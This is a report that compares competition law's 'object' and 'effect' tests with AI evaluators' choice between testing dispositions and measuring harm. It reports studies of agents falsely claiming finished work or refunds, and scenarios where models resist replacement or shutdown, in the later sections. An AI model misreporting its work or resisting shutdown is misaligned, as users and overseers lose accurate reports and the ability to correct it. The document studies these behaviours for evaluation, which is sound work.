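# Object and Effect in Competition Law as a Guide to Evaluating AI Behavior

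## The legal distinction and the choice facing AI evaluators

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, prohibits businesses from weakening the rivalry between them by agreement or by misusing market power. Courts can condemn an agreement in two ways. They can decide, without studying the market, that agreements of that kind are harmful by nature, which EU lawyers call a restriction "by object". Or they can study the market and establish that the agreement harmed competition, or probably would, which is a restriction "by effect".

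People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar choice. They can test whether a model tends to behave harmfully, or they can measure how its behavior affects its users and everyone else. Evaluators can test for harmful tendencies before release, but they may penalize a model whose bad habit hurts nobody. Evidence of actual harm is more convincing, but evaluators usually get it after the harm has occurred.

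### Object and effect

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) is the EU's rule on agreements between businesses. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements, decisions by trade associations and looser forms of coordination that may affect trade between member states and "have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". The paragraph's examples include fixing prices, limiting production and sharing markets or sources of supply.

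Courts read the "or" literally, so either an anticompetitive object or an anticompetitive effect is enough. They consider the object first and need to examine effects only if they find no anticompetitive object. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated this order in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), a dispute over a pact among Portuguese football clubs not to hire players who had ended their contracts citing the pandemic. It added that courts must interpret "object" strictly, so that it covers only coordination harmful enough to make an inquiry into effects unnecessary. To decide whether an agreement is that harmful, a court looks at its content, its economic and legal context and its aims.

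The standard case is a price-fixing cartel, such as three cement makers agreeing on what they will all charge. Lawyers call such an agreement horizontal because the parties compete with one another. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats horizontal cartels that fix prices, limit capacity or allocate customers as core examples of the "object" category because they are liable to raise prices or reduce output. An authority that proves the cement makers' agreement does not have to show that any builder paid more because of it.

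An exclusive supply contract is a vertical agreement, meaning one between firms at different stages of production. The European Commission (2022), in its guidelines on vertical restraints, defines it as an arrangement that obliges or induces a supplier to sell only or mainly to one buyer. Such a contract can cut off other buyers' access to supplies, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Whether it does depends on facts outside the contract. In the Commission's example, a component maker with 35% of its market and a buyer with 40% agree to develop a new version of a component, and both invest heavily. For five years they trade that version only with each other, but they remain free to deal with anyone in other versions. The Commission expects this agreement to be permitted, since other component makers could develop something similar. It is much less favorable to exclusivity that lasts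 more than five years, and it warns that almost any exclusive supply obligation in favor of a dominant buyer may seriously harm competition.

The same reasoning applies to the reverse contract, in which a buyer ties itself to one seller. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991) arose from a dispute over a Frankfurt publican's deposit. The brewery had let him the pub, and he had promised to buy at least 132 hectolitres of its beer a year. When the contract ended, the brewery deducted some 6,000 marks from the deposit, and the publican argued that competition law made the contract void. The judges saw advantages for both sides in contracts of this type. The publican typically gets premises, equipment or a cheap loan, and the brewery gets a guaranteed outlet and can plan its sales. But the judges did not clear such contracts for that reason.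 They held that where an agreement has no anticompetitive object, a court must still find out whether it has an anticompetitive effect. Here that depended largely on how many other pubs had similar ties and whether a new brewer could still enter the market, because many tied pubs together may harm competition even though one does not.

Article 101(3) can exempt an agreement that falls under Article 101(1) if it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also contain no restriction unnecessary to those aims, and it must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The Commission expects the component makers in its example to qualify for this exemption. Because the wording covers "any agreement", a restriction by object may in principle qualify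 too, though price-fixers would have trouble showing that consumers benefited.

Article 102 prohibits firms that hold a dominant position from abusing it, for instance by excluding competitors from the market. It applies even without an agreement between firms. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), the Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses on September 3, 2026, and then withdrew guidance from 2009 that had promoted an "effects based" approach to such abuses.

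US law draws a similar distinction in a different way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract "in restraint of trade", but American judges have long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They usually identify these by applying the rule of reason. As the majority explained in the US Supreme Court's *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), the judge or jury weighs all the circumstances, including the nature of the business, the history and effect of the restraint, and whether the firms have market power. *Tracing the Evolving Scope of the Rule of Reason* (Rooney, Fleming and Polizzano, 2021) calls the rule of reason the presumptive mode of analysis.

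The per se rule is the exception. It treats a whole category of restraints as illegal, without requiring a court to study the particular case. The category includes horizontal price fixing and agreements between competitors to divide markets. The US Supreme Court confines the rule to restraints that "would always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and it expects courts to have considerable experience with a type of restraint before they condemn it wholesale. The Court can also remove a restraint from the category. Agreements between a manufacturer and its retailers on minimum resale prices were illegal per se from 1911 until the Court moved them to the rule of reason in *Leegin*.

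*Formalism in Competition Law* (Lindeboom, 2022) argues that the distinction between object and effect is not a clean contrast between rigid rules and open-minded inquiry. Courts often apply the per se rule less mechanically than its name suggests, the EU's "object" category is looser still, and analysis of effects has fixed rules of its own. The Commission's guidelines support the last point. An exclusive supply contract normally gets a blanket exemption if neither party's market share exceeds 30%, and nobody has to measure anything else.

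### Capability, disposition and outcome

AI evaluators have comparable terms for sorting their evidence. A capability is something a model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines it slightly more precisely as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavorable background conditions. A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions. Many papers call this a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. An outcome is a change in the world, good or bad, that the model's behavior causes.

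A model can have a capability without the matching disposition. It may know how to guide someone toward a biological weapon and decline to do it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that gives models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found general capability largely decoupled from the tendency to behave safely, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other. More capability helps with a task, or at least does not hurt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tendency can be too weak or too strong, and models success as most likely inside an ideal band. With risk aversion, for example, a reckless system gambles away a sure gain, while an overcautious one passes up a good bet.

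An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, might report a task as finished when it is not.

The capability question is whether the agent could have done the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that, as far as anyone can tell, could have. It asked them to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a batch of mathematical proofs. It used only collections that fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so lack of room could not explain a skipped file. The capability to misreport hardly needs a test, since any model that can write a sentence can write "done".

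The experiment was designed to detect disposition. Across 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9%, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final report misled the reader, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, so they did not have to guess at intent. The definition of "misleading" still mattered a good deal. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only about 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve agents. When silence is also counted, it misled in about 76%, well above Claude Opus 5 at 59%.

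Outcomes come later. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. The customer believes the matter is closed, the money never comes, and nobody notices until the damage has built up. Advani compared agents' claims with the final state of the database in 9,876 customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which ended in failure. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures in airline and retail work, but in only 3% in telecom work, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That gap is a reason to keep "under given conditions" in the definition of a disposition, although Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more such settings.

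Even so, the customers were simulated, so no real person lost $686. Advani measured false claims and inferred the harm. Smyth and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by planting defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A user who trusted such a report might well ship the defects, though no one did in the experiment.

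The same behavior can also cause vastly different amounts of harm. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies misleading reports, and overstated success accounts for 235 of the claims, or 69.3%. In one of them, a coding agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the pending request drew on. Somebody has to upload them again, which is a nuisance but much less harmful than a missing refund or a hole in a payment system.

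### What rests on the answer

The companies that build the models do much of this testing themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards it publishes with its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding traffic. METR, an outside evaluation group, also reports overclaiming, and university researchers run their own tests.

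*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the purposes evaluations may serve, including tracking progress, estimating risks and giving assurance that a system is safe. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, retrain it or add safeguards, and a business has to decide whether an agent may issue refunds without supervision. The framework also notes that the same result can mean different things in healthcare and in entertainment. A court looks at the market before it judges a beer contract for a similar reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that a country or company that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may want to warn others. It also says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior, so a clean result deserves less trust than a bad one.

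Evaluators must decide when they may condemn a model on its disposition alone and when someone must measure the harm first. Falsely reporting that work is finished seems a fair candidate for condemnation without measuring the harm, because it is hard to think of a user who benefits from being told that unfinished work is done. Risk aversion seems a poor candidate, since the right amount depends on the task. These are first impressions, and competition lawyers have spent decades learning how far to trust such impressions.

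This report draws the general comparison between the two fields to address that question. The comparison is not settled doctrine in either field, and the closest published work covers only the algorithms firms use to set prices. It also has an obvious weakness, which is that an evaluator who skips the effects must infer more than a judge who does the same. By the time a court sees a cartel, the firms have already made their agreement, whereas a model's disposition is an estimate, from a sample of test runs, of what the model will do later and in other settings.

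## How courts decide that conduct is harmful by its object

A judge who condemns an agreement by its object can examine the agreement but must still infer the harm. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires that the agreement's content, context and objective aims together reveal a "sufficient degree of harm" to competition.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has never quantified "sufficient". It came closest to explaining how strict the standard is in *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission* (2014), a case about French bank cards known as *Cartes Bancaires*. The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to the European Commission's decisions, had reasoned that an agreement need only be capable of restricting competition in its context. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals on points of law, rejected this and held that the harm must follow from the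 nature of the agreement. Otherwise the Commission could skip proving effects for agreements that nobody had established to be harmful. Many ordinary contracts are capable of restricting competition in some market, as those of the tied pubs of Frankfurt were, so a test of mere capability would leave few cases that required an inquiry into effects.

### The Portuguese football pact

*CD Tondela*, the dispute over the Portuguese clubs' hiring pact, shows each stage of the test. The Portuguese league stopped its season on March 12, 2020, with ten fixtures left in each of the top two divisions. On April 7 the presidents of the First Division clubs met by video, with the league's president present. They announced that no club would hire a player who ended his contract citing difficulties caused by the pandemic, including a longer season. Second Division clubs joined the next day. Portugal's competition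 authority suspended the pact on May 26, and in April 2022 it found that the pact restricted competition by object. The league and the clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court hearing the appeal asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply Article 101. The Court of Justice interprets EU law in such references, and the national court then decides the case.

A court first compares the content of an agreement with forms of coordination that EU law already treats as harmful by nature. One of these, named in Article 101(1)(c), is the sharing of "sources of supply". The judges held that a promise between clubs not to hire one another's players can be equivalent to it, since trained players are an input that clubs compete to obtain. The clubs had not agreed on wages, but the pact could still affect pay indirectly, because players who cannot move have less bargaining power, even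 with their current club. The judges called the pact a manifest restriction of something essential to top-level sport. They also held that a court can never decide that an agreement is harmful by its object from its content alone.

How closely a court must examine context depends on the conduct. For cartels that share markets or shut out potential competitors, it may examine only what is strictly necessary to establish the restriction. If the conduct is not necessarily as harmful, the court must examine in more depth the nature of the goods or services, how the market actually works and, where necessary, the rules and institutions that govern it. The authority must also be able to point to a "manifest anticompetitive rationale".

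Whether its analysis is brief or detailed, a court does not have to examine an agreement's effects, whether actual or potential, good or bad. It will probably notice some effects when it studies how the market works, but it studies the context only to check that the agreement is the kind of agreement it appears to be. For example, two bus companies that promise to stay out of each other's cities appear to be sharing a market. If the law already gives each company a monopoly in its own city, the promise restricts no competition, and a court can establish that from the legislation without data on fares or passengers.

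Some of the context in *CD Tondela* favored the clubs, and some counted against them. A football club, unlike a cement maker, needs its rivals to stay in business because it can't play without them. A league also needs some balance between its teams, and the Court accepted that sports associations may legitimately keep squads fairly stable during a season. But the clubs made this rule themselves, as businesses, and the Portuguese court still has to establish how far the league endorsed it. The pandemic created no exception to Article 101, but the national court must take into account that in April 2020 nobody knew whether or when the season would resume, while some players' contracts were due to run out on June 30.

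Courts then consider the agreement's aims. The Portuguese court found that the pact aimed to restrict competition for players, which was plain from its terms, and to keep squads together, so that richer clubs could not strengthen themselves and weaken their opponents by hiring their players before the last matches. The Court of Justice held that the national court could validly find both aims, and that the second was objectively favorable to competition. It distinguished this from an agreement that combines an anticompetitive aim with one that is legitimate but neutral for competition. An example of such an agreement would be cement makers fixing prices to pay for safer quarries. Quarry safety has nothing to do with competition between cement makers, whereas the clubs' argument concerned competition on the field.

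The clubs' argument about stable squads fits the pact less closely than it first appears to. Much of the worry about squads concerned contracts due to expire, but the announcement covered only players who ended their contracts themselves. The league, the players' union and the coaches' association dealt with expiring contracts separately on May 4, in a memorandum that extended them to the end of the season. The Portuguese court will have to ask how far the argument applies to the players the pact covered.

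The Court answered that a pact like this one must count as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context makes clear the specific reasons why it should not. General references to the pandemic or the special nature of sport are not enough. The reasons must come from an analysis of competition, and an authority that condemns the pact must give equally precise reasons. The Court did not say how the case should be decided.

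The classification matters a great deal to the parties. An agreement that restricts competition only by effect can fall outside Article 101(1) if it serves a legitimate public interest, such as the regular running of a sporting competition, by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate. The Court has ruled that restrictions by object cannot be justified this way, which leaves only the exemption in Article 101(3). A finding of object would also spare the authority from having to examine the pact's actual effects, which may be few because it ran for seven weeks in a season that had stopped.

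The Court of Justice of the European Union left the test unchanged in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG and Others v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV*, decided on July 9, 2026. The German football federation had made rules for clubs and players who use agents. Among other things, the rules required agents to register and barred them from taking a share of a club's future transfer income or earning commission when a minor moved. Agents are not members of the federation, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the public-interest exception could cover rules that bind outsiders in this way. The Court of Justice held that it could, so long as the rules did not restrict competition by object. It added that reaching outsiders does not in itself make rules harmful by nature, though such rules can still restrict competition by object.

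### What the French bank cards case excluded

*Cartes Bancaires* is the best guide to the evidence that does not count toward a finding of object. The group of that name ran France's main bank card system. Some member banks mostly issued cards to customers, while others did more "acquiring", which means signing up shops and handling their card payments. In 2002 the group introduced three charges: one on banks that issued many cards but acquired little, one on new members, and one on inactive members that suddenly began issuing. The first charge applied if a bank's share of all acquiring was less than half its share of all issuing, so a bank with 1% of the acquiring and 4% of the issuing had to pay. The money went to banks that did not owe the charge, in proportion to their acquiring.

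The Commission concluded that the charges were meant to hold back newcomers, such as online banks, foreign banks and large retailers. It had inspected the group's premises and found documents in which, on its reading, the main members discussed impeding new entrants and protecting their own revenue. The General Court upheld the decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside.

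The banks' documents could not by themselves show that the fee schedule restricted competition by object. Courts may take the parties' intentions into account, but intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of object. A cartel is still a cartel if its members meant well or pursued a legitimate purpose. Article 101 protects competition, and what an agreement does to competition depends on its terms and its market. The group also argued that the seized comments came from some of its members and did not show what the group as a whole intended. It is not obvious how a court would establish the intention of 148 banks.

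AI evaluators have at least as much reason as courts to avoid basing a judgment on intention, because people disagree about whether a model has intentions in the relevant sense. The study of agents that left files unopened avoided the problem in much the same way as courts do.

The Court of Justice also thought the General Court had examined effects while claiming to examine object. The General Court had asked what choices the first charge left the banks in practice, and concluded that they could either pay or issue fewer cards. It reached this conclusion by analyzing market data, statements from banks and the seized documents. The Court of Justice accepted that the charges might hinder new entrants and even drive them out of the system. But that was a finding about potential effects, and the need for so much evidence was a sign that the charges were not harmful "by their very nature".

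This gives lower courts a rough but usable check. If a judge can see the harm only after working through how firms would respond, the case should probably be assessed by its effects. The boundary is still hard to find in practice. Hungary's supreme court complained in a later card case that once context has to be considered, it becomes particularly unclear where the examination of object ends and the examination of effects begins.

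The context favored the banks. A card system is two-sided, since shops and cardholders will each join only if enough of the other group does. The General Court had recognized this but set it aside because it was examining the market for issuing cards. The Court of Justice held that context includes a neighboring market that interacts with the one in question. In the context of both sides of the system, the charges at most required banks that benefited from other banks' work signing up shops to contribute to its cost. Preventing such free-riding was a legitimate objective, and requiring this contribution is not harmful by nature.

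The judges compared the charges with an arrangement they had condemned by object some years earlier. Ireland's ten principal beef and veal processors had planned to remove competitors by encouraging some of their number to leave the market, which would cut processing capacity by about 25%. The General Court had treated the card charges as analogous because both arrangements discouraged firms from growing past a certain volume. But it had not found that the charges were meant to change the structure of the market by inducing firms to withdraw, so this similarity did not make them the same kind of arrangement.

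The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court. *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)* (Canapa, 2016) reports that the General Court upheld the Commission's decision again, finding that the charges restricted competition by effect. That ruling came in June 2016, twelve years after the charges had stopped applying. In this case, a strict reading of "object" did not lead the courts to clear harmful charges, but it did make reaching the answer very slow.

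### How much experience a category needs

Horizontal price fixing is considered harmful by its object because, in the Court's words in *Cartes Bancaires*, "experience shows" that it leads to lower production and higher prices. Authorities and economists have studied enough cartels that a court can predict the effects of a new one without requiring proof of them. American judges reason similarly when they require considerable experience with a restraint before calling it illegal per se.

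Courts can find it difficult to decide what counts as experience of the *same* conduct. In *Gazdasági Versenyhivatal v Budapest Bank Nyrt. and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an agreement that looked very much like price fixing. When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the shopper's bank, which affects how much the shop is charged. In 1996 seven Hungarian banks, which together held a large part of the national market, agreed on a uniform fee for Visa and MasterCard payments. The fee acted as a minimum for the charges to shops. By 2006 the agreement had 22 parties. In 2009 the Hungarian competition authority fined the original seven banks and the two card companies, basing its decision on both object and effect.

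The agreement only partly resembles a cartel. A cartel of sellers fixes the price that buyers pay, but this agreement included both the banks that received the fee and the banks that paid it. It also set one component of the shops' costs and left the final charge open. The Hungarian supreme court added that the Commission had never taken a firm position on whether such agreements restrict competition by object. A 2020 column on the ruling, published in Competition Policy International, accepts that an agreement between buyers and sellers can have an anticompetitive object, but argues that the presence of both sides raises doubts about whether this one did. The fee also appears to have helped balance the two sides of the card system, and the column argues that this may call for an analysis of effects.

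The Court of Justice left the classification to the Hungarian judges but told them what sort of experience they would need. According to *ECJ tightens preconditions for finding by object antitrust law infringements*, a commentary by the law firm Allen & Overy, that experience must be both "sufficiently solid and reliable" and "sufficiently general and permanent". The firm suggests that the Court spelled this out because the conduct was atypical. Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court, had already questioned during the case whether the Commission's earlier practice, on which the Hungarian authority relied, was enough.

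Chilling Competition's blog post *Case C-228/18 Budapest Bank* (2020) concludes that defendants can use formal economic analysis to show that their agreement has a purpose other than restricting competition, or argue that there is no robust experience of harm from similar agreements. On this reading, economic analysis helps courts identify an agreement's purpose under the object test and does not have to measure its effects.

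If solid experience were always necessary, firms that invented a harmful practice would escape the object category. The Lundbeck litigation tested whether it is. Lundbeck made the antidepressant citalopram. The active ingredient was in the public domain, but Lundbeck still held patents on processes for making it. Steptoe's *The long awaited Court of Justice of the EU judgments* describes how in 2002 Lundbeck paid makers of generic drugs to stay out of the market or leave it, and bought up their inventory. Lawyers call these reverse payments, because in an ordinary patent dispute the accused infringer would pay the patent holder. In 2013 the Commission found a restriction by object. It estimated that the payments roughly matched what the generic firms could have expected to earn by competing.

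One of those firms, Generics (UK), brought a parallel appeal, arguing that the authorities had no prior experience showing that settlements of this type were harmful. The General Court had already held that the Commission did not need to have condemned the same type of agreement before. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a test based on the logic of the agreement itself. Settlements with reverse payments do not always restrict competition by object, but they do if the payment can have no explanation other than the two firms' shared commercial interest in not competing. A court therefore asks whether the net gain was large enough to induce the generic firm to stay out of the market, though the gain need not exceed what the firm would have earned by winning its patent case. Under its UK agreement, Generics (UK) had a guaranteed profit of £5 million from selling Lundbeck's own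 product, without the risk of launching a rival.

Courts can use the test to distinguish between similar agreements. Lundbeck's settlement with another firm, Neolab, also involved a reverse payment, but the General Court treated it as legitimate because it concluded that the purpose was to resolve a dispute, not to delay a generic drug. Generics (UK) objected that the two outcomes were inconsistent. The objection has some merit, because the distinction depends on a judgment about purpose that a firm might struggle to predict when signing.

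Lundbeck lost its case on March 25, 2021. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-591/16 P / Judgment* (2021), the Court also addressed the complaint that fines for such agreements were new. The principle that there can be no penalty without clear law lets courts clarify liability gradually, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable.

*Budapest Bank* requires solid experience before an agreement can be found harmful by its object, while *Lundbeck* lets an authority condemn a new kind of agreement. The two are consistent if the experience required is of how an agreement works rather than of its legal form. Reverse-payment settlements were new to the Commission, but paying a rival to stay out of a market is an old practice with well-known consequences. The Hungarian fee agreement had a familiar form, since competitors had agreed on a price, but it worked differently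 from a cartel price, and nobody could say with much confidence what the fees would have been without it.

*Lundbeck* is probably the more useful case for AI evaluators, because they often meet a behavior before anyone has recorded its results. They could condemn it without such a record if it worked in the same way as something with a known history of harm and they had ruled out innocent explanations. Both conditions are hard to meet. If a behavior merely resembled a harmful one, evaluators would be in the same position as the Hungarian authority and would still need evidence of its results.

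### The quarrel over *Allianz Hungária*

Many competition lawyers think that context now plays too large a role in the object test, and they trace the problem to the 2013 judgment in *Allianz Hungária*. Hungarian insurers had agreed with car dealers, who also repaired insured cars, on repair rates that rose with the number of policies the dealers sold. Although this was a vertical arrangement and very different from a cartel, the Court of Justice held that it could restrict competition by object if it was likely to eliminate or seriously weaken competition in car insurance. To judge that, the national court was to consider the structure of the market, the other channels for selling insurance and the insurers' market power, all of which one would examine in an effects case. In *Kártyatrükk* ("Card Trick"), an article on *Budapest Bank*, Gál (2020) identifies *Allianz* as the first case to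 bring elements of effects analysis into the object test.

The competition scholar Csongor István Nagy argues against this development in *EU competition law devours its children*. He describes the object category as a fairly clear list of "pigeonholes" that was never meant for assessing real agreements one by one. A court asks whether an agreement falls into one of them, or occasionally whether to create a new one, and it looks mainly at the agreement's text, with limited help from surrounding facts. Such a list is useful because firms can read it in advance and courts can apply it with little work. If judges examine the circumstances of each agreement before deciding whether it belongs on the list, most of that benefit is lost, and they might as well have examined its effects.

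Critics also argue that *Allianz* could lead to harmless agreements being condemned. Previously, an agreement outside the established categories could be condemned only if someone proved that it did harm. After *Allianz*, an authority could use contextual facts to argue that the agreement was harmful by object, without meeting the full standard of proof for effects. A finding of object would then condemn the agreement automatically and deprive its parties of defenses.

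One objection to fixed categories is that they also condemn harmless agreements that take a prohibited form. A rule against competitors agreeing on prices would catch the Hungarian interchange fee whether it raised or lowered charges to shops. The categories also did not always provide the certainty that Nagy wants from them. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Restrictions by object* (2014) compares the traditional approach to the way people recognize a duck or an elephant. Authorities relied on experience and intuition, so outside hardcore cartels their decisions risked looking arbitrary.

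The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of context. In *Allianz* the Court used context to include an agreement in the object category even though its terms alone would not have put it there, whereas in *Cartes Bancaires* it used context to take an agreement out of that category. Nagy's worry about false condemnation applies mainly to the first use. His worry about lost certainty applies to both, because a firm that can argue that its conduct falls outside a category will usually do so, and its competitors and employees will not know how the conduct will be treated until it has finished arguing.

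*CD Tondela* suggests that the Court has moved some distance toward Nagy's position without abandoning context. The Court began by classifying the pact, based on its terms, as a sharing of sources of supply. It kept the inquiry short for cartels, where the list is most reliable, and used context mainly to decide whether conduct should be taken out of the by-object category. But it also repeated that some conduct may be a restriction by object only in certain market circumstances, so context can still bring conduct into the category, as *Allianz* allowed.

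The case also gives each side some evidence. Under a strict no-poach rule, a court would have condemned the clubs without considering a serious argument about competition itself, that teams losing players to rivals in June might have spoiled the competition in July. But nobody has yet established that the pact was harmless, so the case does not prove that a fixed rule would have given the wrong result. Considering the argument has clearly taken time, because the clubs made their announcement in April 2020, and six years later the Court of Justice sent the question back to the Portuguese court without deciding it for this particular pact.

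The better compromise seems to be to let context remove conduct from the list of object restrictions more easily than it adds conduct to the list. A firm that agrees to something on the list has been warned, so an authority can reasonably ask it for specific reasons why its agreement should be treated differently. A firm has no such warning about an unlisted agreement, and if an authority needs a market study to explain the harm, it should do the study properly and treat the case as an effects case. The same rule would suit a list of AI behaviors that evaluators condemn without measuring the harm. A developer could argue that a listed behavior was harmless in its setting, but an evaluator could not use the setting alone to add a behavior to the list after seeing the results.

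## Testing an AI model for a harmful disposition

A list of behaviors that evaluators condemn without measuring the harm is useful only if evaluators can tell which models behave that way. To find out, they have to invent situations, run a model through them many times, grade its behavior, and infer its tendencies from the grades.

### Scenarios, grades and inferences

A scenario has to give the model some reason to misbehave, because a model can correctly say that lying is wrong and still lie when the truth is awkward. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, assembled 904 scenarios in which good behavior has a downside. In one example, the model has told a user that the finances of their business do not work, and the user replies by mentioning experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it stands by its criticism despite the credential. In other scenarios,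 the simulated user pushes harder only if the model shows signs of giving way.

Petrova and Burden also recruited 100 people with AI expertise to rate 100 of the scenarios for realism and for plausibility, meaning how likely the exchange was to occur in real use. Each scenario had five raters, and the average scores were 4.10 out of 5 for realism and 3.86 for plausibility. Some of the scenarios are deliberate attacks that ordinary users seldom attempt. Every such test involves a trade-off between plausibility and bringing out bad behavior, because the situations most likely to bring it out tend to be unusual.

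A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. The test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore words each question six ways, including questions about whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator. The six answers are correlated, so they provide less evidence than answers to six separate questions would.

Evaluators usually have another AI model do the grading. Petrova and Burden had Claude Opus 4.5 mark each conversation from 1 to 5, and compared its marks with those of human raters on 50 conversations. The marks were within one point of each other in 84% of cases. The model and the raters agreed much less about the reasons, and hardly at all about which of the listed failures had occurred. This disagreement would matter to an appeal court, which can set aside a judgment for its reasoning even if the result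 turns out to be right, as happened in *Cartes Bancaires*.

The choice of grader can greatly change the result. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five sets of safety tests and applied every set's grading procedure to every set's prompts, using 13 openly available models. The graders disagreed widely, although all five sets draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. For prompts from one set, ForbiddenQuestions, that set's own grader judged 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four judged about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The harshest grader counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details.

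Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the safest and least safe models mostly kept the same rank when the prompts and grader changed. Models in the middle changed rank more, and one adapted for finance shifted by as many as nine places. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident about the models at the top and bottom, but a verdict on one in the middle depends partly on who wrote the grading instructions. Some scores are even less informative. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a program that always answered "unsafe" on the R-Judge test would beat five of the 21 models that produced valid results.

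Once the grading is done, the simplest way to infer a tendency is to count failures, but the count depends on the scenarios. If a model resists being shut down, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could lead a model to do almost anything. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate such explanations by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. If the model misbehaves less often when nobody threatens to replace it, self-preservation becomes a more likely explanation.

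The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied 12 features across 11 scenarios and 23 AI models and collected 628,653 samples. The features included whether the model's goal conflicted with people's wishes, whether a person would review its actions, and the date. A statistical model predicted the odds of misbehavior by adding up each feature's contribution. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%. Where a stated goal or a conflict of goals had a clear effect, it increased misbehavior in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehavior would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences.

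The first versions of these scenarios typically produced no misbehavior, so the team kept revising them until some appeared. It tested the revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, which makes the comparisons between features reasonably fair. But the overall rate of misbehavior is a very poor guide to ordinary use. Similarly, an investigator who redrafts a contract until someone signs it learns something about that person, but not how often they sign such contracts. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that their precautions do not address this problem.

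### A model with an "ideal band"

A count of failures also mixes up what a model tends to do with how demanding the tasks were. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separate the two by placing the model and the task on the same scale. They start from item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to score tests. For a capability, the chance of success is:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

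Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the probability of success rises as capability passes difficulty. That probability always increases with capability, and it is one half when capability equals difficulty.

The curve for a disposition rises and then falls, so each task has a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

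Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, with reckless models at the negative end. The part of the formula containing b_l falls toward zero when the model has too little risk aversion for the task, and the part containing b_u falls toward zero when it has too much. The range between b_l and b_u is the "ideal band". The other two terms, A and a′, are adjustments that depend on r, half the width of the band. A equals 1/σ(a′r)² and raises the top of the curve to exactly 1, so that a suitable model always gets a task right even if the band is narrow. The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands and keeps the chance of success near one half at the limits.

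In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. The limits for this task are −3 and 1. If a is 1, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of choosing well, and a model at either limit about 54%. A model at +3 has about a 4% chance, because it is so cautious that it nearly always takes the $10.

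How strong a preference can be before it causes a mistake depends on the task, not the model. Suppose a model prefers red things and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A test can find the preference, but someone also has to look at the task to know whether it matters.

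If one of the limits is infinitely far away, the formula reduces to the one for capability. The tendency to falsely report that work is finished seems to fit this form, with an upper limit but no lower one, whereas risk aversion has two limits that vary from task to task.

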